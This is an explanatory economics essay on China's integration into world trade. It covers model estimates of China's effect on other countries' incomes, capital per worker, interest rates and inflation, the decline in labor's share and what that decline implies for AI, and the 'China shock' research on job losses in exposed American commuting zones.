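
Economists can isolate China's effect by changing only China in a model of world trade. Hsieh and Ossa (2016), in *A Global View of Productivity Growth in China*, estimated how much more productive each Chinese industry became between 1995 and 2007. They put those gains into a model of the 14 largest economies, year by year, and held every other country's productivity constant.

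China's real income more than tripled in the model. The cumulative effect on the other countries over twelve years ranged from a loss of about 0.2 percent to a gain of about 0.2 percent and averaged almost exactly zero.

One reason is that people bought little from China. Chinese imports made up an average of 1.3 percent of countries' total spending in 2007, so even if China had given the goods away, buyers would have saved only 1.3 percent on average. The other reason is that Chinese productivity growth didn't lean strongly toward either the country's exports or its imports, according to Hsieh and Ossa. Gains from cheaper goods such as clothing therefore roughly offset the losses Samuelson worried about, which come from China improving at what rich countries export, such as aircraft.

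An earlier model suggests that Samuelson's case may be the wrong one to worry about. di Giovanni, Levchenko and Zhang (2014) compared two futures for China across 75 economies. In one, all its industries improve at the same rate, and in the other, the industries where it lags furthest behind catch up fastest. Most countries gained more in the second. With only two countries, as in Samuelson's model, China has less to offer the United States as the two become more alike. But when many other countries already export clothing, China is more useful to its trading partners if it makes something else.

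In *Accommodating Emerging Giants in the Global Economy*, Huang, Kleinman and colleagues (2025) covered a much longer period, 1960 to 2020, with a simpler model. They worked backward from trade, income and population data to estimate each country's productivity and trade barriers, then changed only China's productivity. China's growth reduced the American share of world income, mostly because it made world income larger. It also made Americans better off, but by less than 0.2 percent over the six decades. Gains in other countries ranged from about 0.1 to 1.1 percent. The United States is near the low end because it is so large that Americans mostly buy from each other. AEI welcomed the study in *The China Shock Revisited Again* as context that had been missing from the argument over China.

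The result is reassuring about the average, but it depends partly on how simple the model is. Each country has only one industry, so China can't catch up in some industries and fall behind in others, which leaves out the problem Samuelson raised. Huang and colleagues list that limitation. They also treat capital as part of labor's productivity and give each country a single representative consumer, so their model can't show the outcome Freeman predicted, in which wages fall while profits rise. A small effect on national income can accompany a large effect on wages. With Freeman's numbers, total income in the old market economies rises by 3 percent while their workers lose 15 percent.

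Hsieh and Ossa do include capital, but they report national income too, and they hold the size of each country's manufacturing workforce fixed, although China's was growing fast as villagers moved to the cities. They think their results are best taken as orders of magnitude. Their experiment also starts with China already trading and estimates what its productivity growth added. The doubling happened mainly because barriers fell, and they suspect that lower barriers explain the surge of cheap Chinese exports more than productivity does.

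Zylkin instead estimated the effect of China's expanding trade, which he credited with 1.2 percent of the rest of the world's growth between 1993 and 2007 and 8.8 percent between 2008 and 2011, when there was much less growth. Poorer countries and those around the Pacific gained most. If the rest of the world's income grew by 50 percent in the first period, China's trade contributed 0.6 percent of income, which is more than in the other two studies but still small.

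### Did capital per worker recover?

Newer data make it possible to check Freeman's forecast that the capital-labor ratio would take about three decades to return to its old level. In October 2025 the Groningen Growth and Development Centre released version 11.0 of the Penn World Table, the database Freeman used, with figures up to 2023. FRED, the data service of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, publishes the table's capital and employment figures for China as *Capital Stock at Constant National Prices for China* and *Number of Persons Engaged for China*.

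| China | Capital (trillions of 2021 dollars) | Workers (millions) | Capital per worker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1990 | 5.8 | 647 | $8,900 |
| 2000 | 15.5 | 724 | $21,400 |
| 2010 | 50.1 | 771 | $65,000 |
| 2023 | 171.1 | 751 | $228,000 |

Capital per Chinese worker grew by more than 10 percent a year from 2000 to 2023. In the matching data series, the United States had $80.8 trillion of capital and 167.5 million workers in 2023, or $482,000 per worker. China now has about twice as much total capital as the United States but a bit under half as much per worker.

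Freeman's figures for 2000 allow a rough estimate of the world's capital per worker. They imply a world capital stock of about $110 trillion, or around $165 trillion at 2021 prices. His ratio without the entrants, $61,300 per worker, becomes about $92,000. The world had some 3.6 billion workers in 2023, so matching that ratio took about $330 trillion of capital. China's stock grew by $156 trillion after 2000, which would have brought the total to $321 trillion even if every other country had only replaced what wore out. The others also added a good deal, so the world must have passed the old ratio before 2023, quite possibly in the 2010s.

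Freeman's harder test was whether capital per worker would catch up with the level it would have reached if the entrants had stayed out. By his figures, capital per worker in the old market economies grew by about 1.4 percent a year in the 1990s. If that growth had continued, it would have reached about $126,000 by 2023, at 2021 prices. To match that, the world outside China would have had to expand its capital by about 2.8 percent a year from 2000. The American capital stock grew by only 1.7 percent a year from 2019 to 2023, but India's and others' grew faster. The world may be close to this level, but the data are too rough to say more, because they combine two editions of the Penn tables and rely on a guess about which year's dollars Freeman used.

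A bigger problem is that the Penn figures for Chinese capital include housing, valued at prices that adjust for how cheaply China builds. An empty apartment block in an inland city doesn't make Chinese workers more productive, let alone American ones. But China also invested $11.9 trillion in infrastructure, machinery, research and other productive capital in 2024, according to McKinsey figures that ITIF (2026), a Washington think tank, reproduced. Roach argued in *China's Economic Ascendancy?* that the country still has too little capital for its vast workforce and should keep investing.

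Freeman knew what share of their income the Chinese saved, but he was too pessimistic because that income grew enormously. In *Neoclassical China*, Ohanian and Yao (2026) found that Chinese income per head rose more than tenfold relative to American income between 1978 and 2023. A standard growth model reproduces this rise fairly well when it includes China's actual catch-up in productivity. Rising productivity kept new factories profitable, and the income from those factories paid for more of them.

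### Why did interest rates fall?

The formula that predicts a 15 percent fall in wages also predicts a 39 percent rise in the return to capital, so a business that used to earn 10 percent on its equipment should have earned about 14 percent. But real interest rates (interest rates minus inflation) fell for two decades. Ten-year US government bonds that protect against inflation yielded about 4 percent in 2000 and less than zero in 2012.

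In a 2005 speech Ben Bernanke, soon to be chairman of the Federal Reserve, blamed the American trade deficit on a "global saving glut". China was saving even more than it invested, and it lent the difference abroad, much of it to the US government. In the textbook account, a poor country short of capital borrows from rich ones instead. A large part of the reason was that China held the yuan down against the dollar, partly by buying American bonds. Kim, De la Barrea and Fukui (2026), in *Currency Pegs, Trade Imbalances and Unemployment*, model how the peg produced a temporary export boom that raised Chinese saving and widened the American trade deficit.

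One speaker at a Boston Fed conference agreed that the cause lay outside the United States, because American overspending would have made interest rates unusually high. But he preferred to call it an "investment drought." The term describes much of East Asia after its 1997 financial crisis, when firms cut back on building, but it fits China poorly, since China more than tripled its capital stock between 2000 and 2010.

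Both explanations concern the market for safe bonds, whereas Freeman's argument is about the return on factories, offices and machines. Caballero, Farhi and Gourinchas (2017), in *Rents, Technical Change, and Risk Premia*, showed that the return on American business capital stayed roughly steady or rose while bond yields fell. Investors may have begun to demand more compensation for risk. Firms with more market power may also have been earning higher profits, which statisticians count as a return on capital even when they result from having few competitors.

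Low interest rates weaken Freeman's case but don't refute it. A 39 percent rise in business returns should have been visible, and a steady return is weak evidence that capital was scarce. The simplest reading is that the entering countries brought many savers as well as workers, and that their savings reached the bond market well before capital per worker had recovered.

### Did the larger workforce hold down inflation?

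The economists Charles Goodhart and Manoj Pradhan think the doubling of the labor supply explains much more than wages. In *The Great Demographic Reversal* (2020), they argue that the entry of China and Eastern Europe, together with the large postwar generation in the rich countries, more than doubled the labor available to the world trading system between 1991 and 2018. In their view, workers lost bargaining power, so wages and prices rose slowly, and central banks took credit for low inflation that was largely due to demographics. They also attribute the period's low interest rates to high saving by working-age people and by China. They expect these trends to reverse as China and the rich countries age, with fewer workers, higher pay, more inflation and less inequality.

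Cheap imports helped to keep the price of goods down, but it is much less clear whether they lowered inflation overall. If goods make up a quarter of what people buy and get 2 percent cheaper every year, a central bank that wants 2 percent inflation can cut interest rates until the prices of everything else rise by 3.3 percent a year. Donald Kohn of the Federal Reserve reviewed his colleagues' speeches on the subject in 2006 and reported in *The Effects of Globalization on Inflation and the Implications for Monetary Policy* that no consensus had emerged. The biggest fall in American inflation, from over 13 percent in 1980 to under 4 percent in 1983, also came years before the 1.5 billion workers entered world markets.

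Fewer workers haven't reliably led to higher wages either. Freeman pointed out that Europe's labor supply grew slowly in the 1980s and 1990s without causing a shortage of workers or ending youth unemployment. In the United States, young people's pay fell relative to older workers' when the baby boomers started work in the 1970s, but it didn't recover when much smaller generations followed them.

Japan is the most obvious counterexample. Its working-age population has been shrinking since the mid-1990s, yet wages and prices barely changed for most of that time. Goodhart and Pradhan answer that Japanese firms could move production to China, and that they will lose this option as China ages. This is a fair reply, but it means Japan isn't evidence for their theory either.

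Employers will still be able to find workers outside China. The UN projections in Freeman's paper had the world's population aged 15 to 59 growing from 3.6 billion in 2000 to 4.8 billion in 2025, then much more slowly to 5.4 billion in 2050, with India alone adding 70 million between 2025 and 2050. Whether those workers can replace China's depends on whether their countries build the factories and ports.

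Goodhart and Pradhan forecast in 2020 the inflation that followed the pandemic, and they seemed vindicated when it came. But American inflation fell from 9 percent in mid-2022 to about 3 percent two years later, although the population had not become younger. China's consumer prices rose by just 0.2 percent in 2023 and again in 2024, even though its workforce had peaked in about 2015.

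## How much of the fall in labor's share came from global competition?

Global competition probably caused about a quarter of the fall in labor's share in rich countries, though estimates for the United States range from a minor part to nearly all of it. Imports fit the American decline of the 2000s fairly well but fit the decline since 2019 badly. Much of Europe's decline came before the 1.5 billion workers entered world markets. The cause matters for forecasts about AI because abundant labor and cheap capital can both reduce labor's share, but they imply opposite effects from adding more capital.

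### The size and timing of the fall

American businesses outside farming paid 52.7 percent of their output as wages and benefits in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). That is the lowest share since the series began in 1947. Scheid (2026), writing for S&P Global, gives averages of 62.4 percent for the 1980s and 61.7 percent for the 1990s. The share was 63.9 percent in early 2000, according to Popular Information's *A new low for American workers*.

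A broader measure covers the whole economy, including government. The annual figures below are from the Bureau of Economic Analysis's *Shares of gross domestic income* (2025), and the latest figure is from Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026).

| Year | Employees' pay and benefits as a share of US income |
| --- | --- |
| 1929 | 49.5% |
| 1970 | 58.4% |
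| 1990 | 57.0% |
| 2000 | 56.6% |
| 2014 | 52.2% |
| 2019 | 53.3% |
| 2024 | 51.9% |
| 2026, third quarter | 49.6% |

The two measures show similar declines. Nonfarm businesses produce about 76 percent of GDP, so the 11.2-point fall in their labor share since 2000 equals about 8.5 points of GDP. The broader measure fell by 7 points.

The timing of the fall in America's labor share fits the surge in Chinese exports better than the doubling of the global workforce. By Freeman's count, the doubling was complete in 2000, but the labor share hardly moved during the 1990s. It fell between 2000 and 2014.

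But starting in 2000 makes the fall look larger, because many technology and finance workers were then cashing in stock options, which statisticians count as pay. Elsby, Hobijn and Şahin (2013), in *The Decline of the U.S. Labor Share*, traced about half of the rise and fall in payroll's share between 1998 and 2003 to a few such industries. The fall from 1997 to 2014 is 2.8 points, compared with 4.4 from 2000.

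The share has fallen by nearly 4 points since 2019. Chinese competition is an unlikely cause, since China's share of American imports was shrinking for most of that time. Scheid attributes at least part of the latest decline to AI, but AI can't explain the beginning of it, because the share had already dropped to 51.7 percent in 2022, before most firms had tried generative AI. *The Post‑COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (Liberty Street Economics, 2026), by New York Fed economists, found little unusual about the episode. Labor's share rose in the 2020 recession and fell in the recovery, as it did in the cycles before 2000. The economists didn't test for an effect of AI.

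Labor's share has also fallen outside the United States. Loukas Karabarbounis reviewed the evidence for the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* in 2024, and the journal's managing editor, Timothy Taylor, summarized the review in Conversable Economist's *Declining labor share measurement and causes* (2024). Labor's share had fallen in 13 of the 16 largest economies, including Germany, Japan, China, India and Mexico. The exceptions were Brazil, Britain and Russia.

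The timing varies, though. Continental Europe had a large fall between 1980 and 1995. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, found that labor's share rose slightly from 1995 to 2021 in eleven rich countries, including Germany, France, Britain and Japan. The increase was about 0.06 percent a year, or roughly 1 percentage point in total. If Chinese competition strongly reduced labor's share everywhere, the share should have fallen in these countries during those years.

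In China, the official provincial accounts show labor's share falling by about 12 percentage points between 1995 and 2007. The economists Chong-En Bai and Zhenjie Qian attributed about half of the fall to a change in 2004, when statisticians stopped counting the income of self-employed business owners as pay. Much of the rest came from people leaving farming, where the accounts treat nearly all income as labor income. China's labor share has partly recovered since about 2011.

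### What counts as pay

A self-employed plumber's income combines pay for her work with profit from her van and tools, and statisticians have to guess the split. The Bureau of Labor Statistics assumes that self-employed people earn as much per hour for their work as employees do. Elsby and colleagues showed that this assumption put the labor income of the self-employed at 121 percent of their total income in 1987 and 55 percent in 2012.

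The official measure of labor's share fell by 6.4 percentage points between its 1948–87 average and 2010–12. Two other ways of splitting self-employed income between labor and capital give a fall of 3.6 or 4.7 points. About a third of the official decline was therefore an artifact of how that income was split. All the methods give similar results after the mid-1990s, so the official measure's main error was to put the share too high in the 1980s.

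The broader measure has the opposite problem, because it leaves out the self-employed. A much larger fraction of Americans worked for themselves in 1929, on farms and in shops, and that year's 49.5 percent includes none of their earnings. Today's figure is almost identical, but if the self-employed are counted, labor surely received more of the national income in 1929 than it does now.

Tabarrok (2025), in *AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless*, says that the apparent fall in labor's share since the 1990s is due to pay shifting into health insurance and retirement plans. He says workers have received 50 to 60 percent of GDP for at least 200 years. Since the share stayed in that range through two centuries of automation, he doesn't expect AI to drive it to zero.

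He is largely right about the long run. In the Bureau of Economic Analysis data, wages and salaries alone fell from 49.3 percent of national income in 1950 to about 43 percent in 2024. With benefits included, the share fell only from 53.0 to 51.9 percent. But he is wrong about the period he was explaining. Both of the measures above include benefits, and both have fallen a lot since 2000. Benefits also fell, from 10.0 percent of national income in 2020 to 9.1 percent in 2024.

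The objection about housing is stronger, at least against the broader measure. National accounts treat homeowners as if they paid rent to themselves, and count this rent as income but not as pay. Long (2026) notes in *The False Panic Over Workers’ Declining Share of Income* that rental income grew 92 percent between early 2015 and early 2026, while wages and salaries grew 68 percent. Taxes on production, including tariffs, grew 87 percent. So some of labor's lost share went to homeowners and the government. But the Bureau of Labor Statistics' measure, which excludes owner-occupied housing, is also at a record low.

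Long also argues that shareholders did badly, because dividends and interest grew by only 52 percent. Total after-tax profits grew by 113 percent, but companies kept and reinvested most of the increase. Her argument is less reassuring than she suggests, because shareholders also own the profits that companies keep.

Depreciation matters more for AI. Nobody can spend the income that goes to replacing worn-out machines. Suppose a firm produces 100, pays workers 60 and loses 15 to depreciation. Later it still produces 100, but it pays workers 58 and loses 18 because it has switched to computers that last four years. Labor's share of output has fallen by 2 points, but its share of output after depreciation is 71 percent in both cases. Elsby and colleagues found that most of what payroll lost by 2010–12 went to a category that combines rent, interest and depreciation. Corporate profits gained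 only half a point. AI chips wear out or go out of date quickly, so the AI boom will probably widen the gap between labor's share before depreciation and its share after.

Labor's share also depends on how statisticians account for software and research. They used to treat both as running costs and now count them as investment, which adds to income but not to pay. In a 2020 paper, Dongya Koh and two coauthors attributed the entire long-run decline in labor's share in America to this change. Elsby and colleagues thought the 2013 revision, which extended the change to research, had little effect on the trend, partly because it also raised measured pensions.

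None of these adjustments accounts for the rise in pay inequality, because labor income includes a chief executive's bonus as well as a cashier's wages. Excluding the top 1 percent of taxpayers, labor's share fell from just over 60 percent before the 1980s to about 50 percent in 2010, considerably more than the headline figure did.

### The case for imports

Elsby and colleagues made the strongest case that global competition was responsible. They looked at payroll's share of income, which had fallen by 3.9 points, because this measure avoids the problem with the self-employed. For each of 59 American industries, they calculated "import exposure", which is how much more the industry would have to produce if the United States made everything it imports.

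Industries whose exposure rose more between 1993 and 2010 had larger falls in payroll's share. Each extra point of exposure was associated with a fall of 0.87 points. Average exposure rose by about 3.8 points, which implies a fall of 3.3 points, or 85 percent of the total decline.

That number is much less certain than it sounds. The statistical margin of error alone runs from about 1.7 points to more than the whole decline. Elsby and colleagues acknowledge that the relationship isn't necessarily causal. Factories faced most of the imports but also bought most of the robots, so an economist who measures only imports may attribute the effects of both to imports.

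The paper also tested two rival explanations, union decline and cheaper equipment. Private-sector union coverage fell from 14.6 to 7.7 percent between 1987 and 2011, which on its own might account for 1.5 points of the fall in labor's share. The union effect vanished once the analysis included imports, because the industries that lost their unions were largely the ones facing more imports. This doesn't rule out Freeman's view that globalization itself weakened unions. Cheaper equipment had a weak effect, in the wrong direction to explain the fall.

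Some of the fall was in industries that don't compete with foreign goods. Between 1987 and 2011, manufacturing contributed about 2.6 percentage points, and wholesale and retail trade, transportation and utilities contributed another 0.9. Supermarkets, for example, don't compete with supermarkets abroad. They do sell imported goods, which Elsby and colleagues' measure partly counts, but other causes of the fall seem more plausible in these industries.

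Two IMF economists, Abdih and Danninger, also studied American industries and measured how routine each industry's work was. They found that the automation of routine tasks accounted for most of the decline in labor's share and that trade came second. Their result can be reconciled with that of Elsby and colleagues, who had measured the price of equipment but not which jobs it could do.

In 2017, Mai Chi Dao and three IMF colleagues compared changes in labor's share across countries since the early 1990s. In rich countries, they attributed about half of the decline to technology, especially where many people did routine work, and about a quarter to global integration. The estimate of a quarter seems the best single one available, though it depends on a few dozen countries and on rough measures of both causes. In emerging economies, they found that integration was the main cause of the decline.

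### Cheap equipment, automation and large firms

When Elsby and colleagues wrote, the leading alternative explanation was that firms had replaced workers with computers and other equipment, which had become much cheaper relative to consumer goods. Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman tested this in 2014 by comparing trends across dozens of countries. Labor's share had fallen further where investment goods had become cheaper faster. They estimated an elasticity of substitution between capital and labor of about 1.25, and concluded that cheaper investment goods explained roughly half of a 5-point global decline since 1975.

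American data don't fit this well. Capital per worker should have grown faster when labor's share began to fall faster in the 2000s, but it didn't. Wages and productivity also grew more slowly. In the three industries whose equipment prices fell most, payroll's share fell slightly or rose. The explanation also requires an elasticity above 1, but most direct estimates are below 1.

Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo avoid that requirement by treating automation as an increase in the number of tasks machines can do. Suppose making a product takes ten tasks that cost $10 each, and people do seven of them. If a machine takes over one of those seven for $6, the product costs $96 and workers receive $60 of it, so labor's share falls from 70 to 62.5 percent. It would fall even if machines and people were poor substitutes in every other task.

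New tasks for people can offset this. In a 2019 paper, Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated that automation reduced labor demand by about 0.5 percent a year between 1947 and 1987, and that new tasks added back about the same amount. From 1987 to 2017, automation subtracted 0.7 percent a year and new tasks added only about 0.35 percent. Tabarrok's long period of stability is evidence that such offsetting forces exist, but these estimates suggest they had weakened well before generative AI.

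Using those numbers here is somewhat circular. Acemoglu and Restrepo infer automation mainly from falls in an industry's labor share that prices can't explain, so offshoring would look like automation in their calculation. But they also found larger falls in industries with more robots and more routine work, so the falls are unlikely to reflect trade alone.

In a 2020 paper using census data on firms going back to 1982, David Autor and four coauthors found that most of the decline in labor's share came from sales moving toward very large firms, which pay out less of their income to workers. Labor's share at the typical American firm hardly changed. Suppose a small bookshop pays 70 percent of its income to workers and an online retailer pays 50 percent. If each has half the market, labor's share is 60 percent. When the retailer's part grows to three quarters, labor's share falls to 55 percent,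 even though neither company has changed the share it pays to workers. Labor's share also fell more in industries that became more concentrated.

Both of these explanations, like the one based on imports, predict that labor's share will fall within industries, which is what the New York Fed economists found for each of the last three recessions and their aftermaths. Their result rules out the explanation that labor's share fell simply because Americans moved from manufacturing to services with lower labor shares, but it is consistent with the other three.

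The causes also overlap. A company that designs phones in California and has them assembled in Shenzhen is a large firm with a low labor share, and it became one partly by offshoring. Karabarbounis reviewed the evidence in 2024 and found no strong consensus. He thought automation and changes in product markets, including the growth of large firms, were the most plausible explanations, partly because a good explanation has to work in many countries and industries.

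### Why labor's share also fell in China and Mexico

In the simplest trade theory, trade helps whatever a country has plenty of. Workers in labor-abundant countries such as China, India and Mexico should have gained relative to owners of capital, while American workers lost. If labor's share fell in those countries as well as in the United States, either trade wasn't the main cause or the theory is too simple.

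Elsby and colleagues offer two ways to defend the trade explanation. One is that the work that moves abroad is labor-intensive by American standards but capital-intensive by Chinese ones. Suppose wages make up between 50 and 80 percent of the cost of American products, and between 80 and 95 percent of the cost of Chinese ones. If a product with a wage share of 78 percent moves from America to China, the average wage share falls in both countries. It falls in America because one of the most labor-intensive products has left, and in China because the new product is less labor-intensive than anything else made there.

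The other explanation is that a foreign-owned factory may combine modern technology with local wages. If a worker in Shenzhen produces two thirds as much as one in Ohio but earns a tenth of the pay, labor's share in that factory will be very low. Workers there may still earn far more than they did on the farm, which would explain how Chinese wages could multiply while labor's share fell.

These arguments fit Dao and colleagues' finding that integration was the main cause of the fall in labor's share in emerging economies. The arguments show that trade could have reduced labor's share everywhere, but cheap capital and automation could explain such a fall more simply.

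These statistics also mostly miss what owners in rich countries earned by investing abroad. The output of an American-owned factory in Guangdong isn't counted in American business output, so its profits don't lower the official American labor share. In that narrow sense, domestic data understate how much global competition shifted income from workers to owners.

### What each cause implies for AI

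According to the elasticity formula, less capital per worker lowers labor's share only if the elasticity of substitution is below 1, and more capital per worker lowers it only if the elasticity is above 1. If we know why the share fell, we can therefore infer something about the elasticity and predict how more capital will affect labor's share.

Suppose labor's share fell from 67 to 60 percent. If the cause was that capital per worker dropped to 61 percent of what it would have been, as Freeman estimated, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor has to be 0.63. If the cause was cheap equipment that doubled capital per worker, it has to be 1.71. If AI then brings much more capital, and that capital works like ordinary equipment, labor's share would rise under the first elasticity and fall under the second.

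| Cause of the earlier fall | Implied elasticity | Labor's share if capital per worker doubles | Labor's share if it rises tenfold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Abundant labor | 0.63 | 69% | 85% |
| Cheap capital | 1.71 | 53% | 37% |

Depending on its cause, the 7-point fall in labor's share leads to a forecast in which labor recovers everything it lost, or to one in which owners of capital end up with most of the income. On this reasoning, an economist who attributes the fall to competition from China should not be very worried about labor's share under AI.

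But attributing the fall to competition from China doesn't always imply a low elasticity. Capital per worker fell for the world as a whole, while offshoring can raise it in the remaining American factories by moving labor-intensive work abroad. Elsby and colleagues point out that labor's share then falls if the elasticity is above 1. They also suggest that imports may have hit the industries where workers were expensive for what they produced, in which case we could infer very little about the elasticity from the fall.

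Direct estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor tend to be below 1. Autor and Kausik estimate 0.92 for the United States and 0.72 for the eleven other countries, though the second estimate is too imprecise to rule out 1. If these are roughly right, cheaper capital alone would have raised labor's share, so something else must have reduced it. Automation of tasks is the obvious candidate. If it is the cause, the forecasts in the table are unreliable, because labor's share would depend on how many tasks AI takes over and how many new ones people find, and the past elasticity would not predict either well.

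Autor and Kausik argue that a fall in labor's share usually raises wages, because automation increases output by more than it reduces labor's part of it. They attribute 16 percent of American real wage growth between 1954 and 2019 to the declining share. The principle is sound, but the estimate depends on the units used to measure capital. Their formula uses the logarithm of dollars of capital per hour worked, and measuring capital in thousands of dollars, with the same elasticity, would imply that a falling share lowers wages.

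They also limit the argument to competitive markets. They would expect wages to fall along with labor's share if the share fell because large firms gained the power to charge more, since output would not rise to make up for the loss.

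## What did Chinese import competition do to exposed places and workers?

Parts of the United States that made the same goods as China lost many factory jobs after 2000, and the share of their adults with any job fell by almost as much. After 2010 they gained other jobs, mainly in health care, schools and shops, but few of these went to former factory workers. Low-paid factory workers lost the most. Places with many college graduates fared much better, as did Germany and Japan.

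Economists use the term "China shock" for the surge of Chinese manufactured exports from about 1992 to 2010 and its effects on competing industries and places. *The China Syndrome* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2013) reports that annual American imports from China grew from $26 billion in 1991 to $330 billion in 2007, adjusted for inflation, while exports to China reached only $57 billion. Over roughly the same period, the share of working-age Americans employed in manufacturing fell from 12.6 to 8.4 percent. Computers and robots were also spreading, so the national totals don't reveal how much of the fall Chinese imports caused. The three economists compared places to estimate that share.

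### How to measure a town's exposure

They divided the mainland United States into 722 commuting zones, which are groups of counties within which people live and work. A zone's exposure depends on how much of its work was in industries where Chinese imports later grew. In the version they have used more recently, the formula is:

exposure = sum over industries of (industry's share of the zone's jobs) × (rise in imports from China ÷ size of the US market for the industry's goods)

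Suppose imports of Chinese furniture rise by $10 billion, or 20 percent of a $50 billion US market, and imports of Chinese canned food rise by $1 billion, or 1 percent of a $100 billion market. Two towns each have a quarter of their workers in factories. In the furniture town, 20 percent of all workers make furniture and 5 percent make canned food. In the canning town, the shares are reversed. Weighting each industry's percentage by its share of the town's workers gives the furniture town an exposure of 0.20 × 20 + 0.05 × 1, or 4.05 points, and the canning town an exposure of 0.05 × 20 + 0.20 × 1, or 1.2 points.

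Suppose that over the next decade the furniture town loses 7 factory jobs for every 100 adults and the canning town loses 2. The furniture town has 2.85 points more exposure and loses 5 more jobs per 100 adults, so each additional point of exposure leads to the loss of about 1.75 factory jobs per 100 adults. This comparison leaves out anything that affects both towns equally, so it shows only how much worse the more exposed town does. The real studies compare all 722 zones at once and adjust for differences such as region and the size of the manufacturing sector.

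Imports can also rise because American demand rises. In a housing boom, people buy more furniture from both China and North Carolina, which would mask any harm from Chinese competition. Autor and his coauthors therefore predicted each zone's exposure from China's sales, industry by industry, to eight other rich countries, including Germany, Japan and Australia. An American housing boom wouldn't make those countries buy more Chinese furniture. They also used each zone's mix of industries from ten years earlier, in case local firms had already cut back in anticipation of Chinese competition. The final comparison uses only the part of exposure that these figures predict, a method economists call instrumental variables.

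The method fails if something else hit the same industries in every rich country. Automation, for example, might have weakened furniture makers in both America and Germany and let Chinese firms take their customers. Autor and colleagues couldn't rule this out, but they noted that productivity in Chinese manufacturing grew by about 8 percent a year between 1998 and 2007, twice the American rate, and that China was gaining ground even on Mexico. Most of the change therefore seems to have come from China.

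Exposure measures how much import competition a place faced, not how many jobs it lost. San Jose, in Silicon Valley, was one of the two most exposed big commuting zones in the United States because it made so much computer hardware, yet it still got richer. The distinction also matters for the maps economists now draw of exposure to AI.

### Fewer jobs and lower pay

The 2013 paper compares a zone at the 75th percentile of exposure with one at the 25th. Between 2000 and 2007, the number of factory workers fell by 4.5 percent more in the more exposed zone. The share of adults with a job fell by 0.8 percentage points more, and average weekly earnings fell by 0.8 percent more.

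The last two numbers are similar in size but measure very different losses. In a zone with 100,000 working-age adults, of whom 70,000 have jobs, a fall of 0.8 points means 800 fewer people at work. Each of them loses a whole paycheck, which reduces the zone's total pay by about 1.1 percent. Lower earnings for those still working reduce it by another 0.8 percent, or about $6 a week for a worker on $800.

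The earnings figure may also understate the damage, because it covers only people who still have jobs. If a factory lays off its worst-paid workers first, average pay there goes up even though nobody got a raise. This is probably why the paper found no measurable fall in factory pay. Pay fell in other local jobs, where laid-off factory workers were now competing.

The losses from Chinese competition were concentrated in certain places, and much of the damage came through lost jobs. Under Stolper and Samuelson's theory, cheap shirt imports would instead lower the pay of unskilled workers throughout the country, and everybody would keep working. Someone who cleans offices in Houston would lose as much as someone who sews shirts in the Carolinas.

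Government benefits replaced little of the lost income. In exposed zones, disability payments per head rose by more than thirty times as much as payments from Trade Adjustment Assistance, the main federal program for people who lose their jobs to imports. Most people who go on disability benefits stay on them until they retire or die, so these payments mostly went to people who had left work for good.

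### Nearly a decade after the surge

The 2013 study ended while Chinese imports were still growing, so it could not show whether the job losses would last. China's share of American manufactured imports then leveled off, at 23.4 percent in 2010 and 23.6 percent in 2018. *On the Persistence of the China Shock* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2021) could therefore check whether exposed places had recovered by 2019.

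On average, exposed places did not replace most of the factory jobs they lost. Chinese competition lowered the ratio of manufacturing jobs to working-age adults by an estimated 1.54 percentage points, which is 55 percent of the actual fall. For every 100 factory jobs an exposed place lost to this competition, about 86 fewer people had any job, relative to the population. All three estimates are midpoints between results from two data sources.

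| Data | Effect on factory jobs per 100 adults | Actual change | Effect as share of change | Absorbed by lower employment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bureau of Economic Analysis, 2001–2019 (counts jobs) | −1.59 | −2.68 | 59.3% | 97% |
| Census surveys, 2000–2018 (count people with jobs) | −1.49 | −2.92 | 50.9% | 74% |
| Midpoint | −1.54 | | 55% | 86% |

The 59.3 percent, the higher of the two estimates, is a share of the fall in the ratio of factory jobs to working-age adults. Many writers misreport it as the share of American factory job losses that China caused. The working-age population grew by more than 20 million between 2001 and 2019, so the ratio would have fallen by about 1 point even if no factory had cut jobs.

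The estimate also seems at first to conflict with the usual figure of one to two million lost jobs. About 200 million Americans were of working age in 2019, and 1.54 percent of them is about 3 million. The 2013 paper's results imply a loss of about 1.5 million factory jobs between 1990 and 2007. In 2016, Daron Acemoglu, Autor and three coauthors estimated a loss of about 1 million jobs in manufacturing and 2.0 to 2.4 million in the whole economy between 1999 and 2011.

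Most of the gap arises because the earlier papers counted only the part of import growth that they could trace to changes in China, which was roughly half, while the 2021 paper applied its estimate to all of it. Half of 3 million is 1.5 million, which is in the usual range. The smaller numbers seem to be the better estimates, since some of the imports grew only because Americans wanted more phones and toys. All of these counts also assume that local losses add up to a national loss, which the method can't establish.

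The income losses also lasted. In 2019, the extra competition was still reducing income per head by about 1.8 percent in a zone at the 75th percentile of exposure, relative to one at the 25th. Autor and colleagues cite studies that found fewer marriages, more children in poverty and more deaths from drugs and alcohol in exposed places.

Shocks other than trade can also depress local employment for a long time. The American coal industry began to shrink in 1980, and employment rates in coal regions were still low more than 25 years later.

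### Why educated places did better

The commuting zones around Hickory and Raleigh, North Carolina, were both among the 5 percent in the country most exposed to Chinese import competition. In 2000, 43 percent of working-age adults around Hickory worked in manufacturing and 16 percent had a college degree. Around Raleigh, 17 percent worked in manufacturing and 34 percent had a degree.

Zones like Hickory suffered most. In zones with relatively few graduates, each point of exposure reduced factory employment by 1.7 jobs per 100 adults and total employment by 2.5, so other local employers must have cut jobs too. In zones with many graduates, the employment rate eventually rose, partly because people left. Each point of exposure reduced the working-age population there by about 9 percent.

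Earlier competition from Japan fits this pattern. Japanese exports of cars and other durable goods surged between 1975 and 1985, but later research found no effect on employment rates in the American places that competed with them. Those places had higher incomes, more graduates and more patents than the places exposed to Chinese competition.

In *The China Shock Revisited*, Bloom, Handley and colleagues (2024) used confidential Census Bureau records of nearly every private workplace in the country to study the role of education. Like Autor and his coauthors, they found that exposed zones lost factory jobs between 1997 and 2007. But they also found that these zones, on average, gained enough service jobs to make up for the loss.

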